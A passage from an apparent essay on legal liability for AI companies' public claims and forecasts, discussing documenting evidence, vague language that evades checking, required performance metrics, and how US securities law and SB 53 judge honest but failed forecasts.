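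Pao and colleagues advise companies to record the factual basis for each claim before making it, and to use the same terms with every audience. Both measures would make claims more accurate. But they also say that plain, nontechnical language is safer in public statements because courts are less likely to measure it against a legal or industry definition. A company could follow that advice by replacing a checkable claim with one too vague to check. Regulators can limit this by requiring companies to report specific facts, such as a system's success rate, the number of attempts allowed and how often a person has to step in.

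Strict rules could also discourage honest forecasts. Suppose an executive makes ten forecasts, each with a 70% chance of coming true, and describes the odds accurately. On average, three will fail. If the law punished every failed forecast, this executive would be punished despite being honest, and others would learn to predict only what is nearly certain. Liability under US securities law therefore depends on what the speaker knew when making the forecast, and under SB 53 it depends on whether the statement was reasonable under the circumstances.

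Judges and juries may still find a failed forecast less reasonable than it seemed at the time. Cotra underestimated AI progress in January 2026 with no product to sell, but a company that made the same mistake about its own model might struggle to prove it acted in good faith. It could protect itself by recording its evidence and stating the probability when it makes the forecast. Outsiders could then check whether events the company rated 70% likely happened about 70% of the time.
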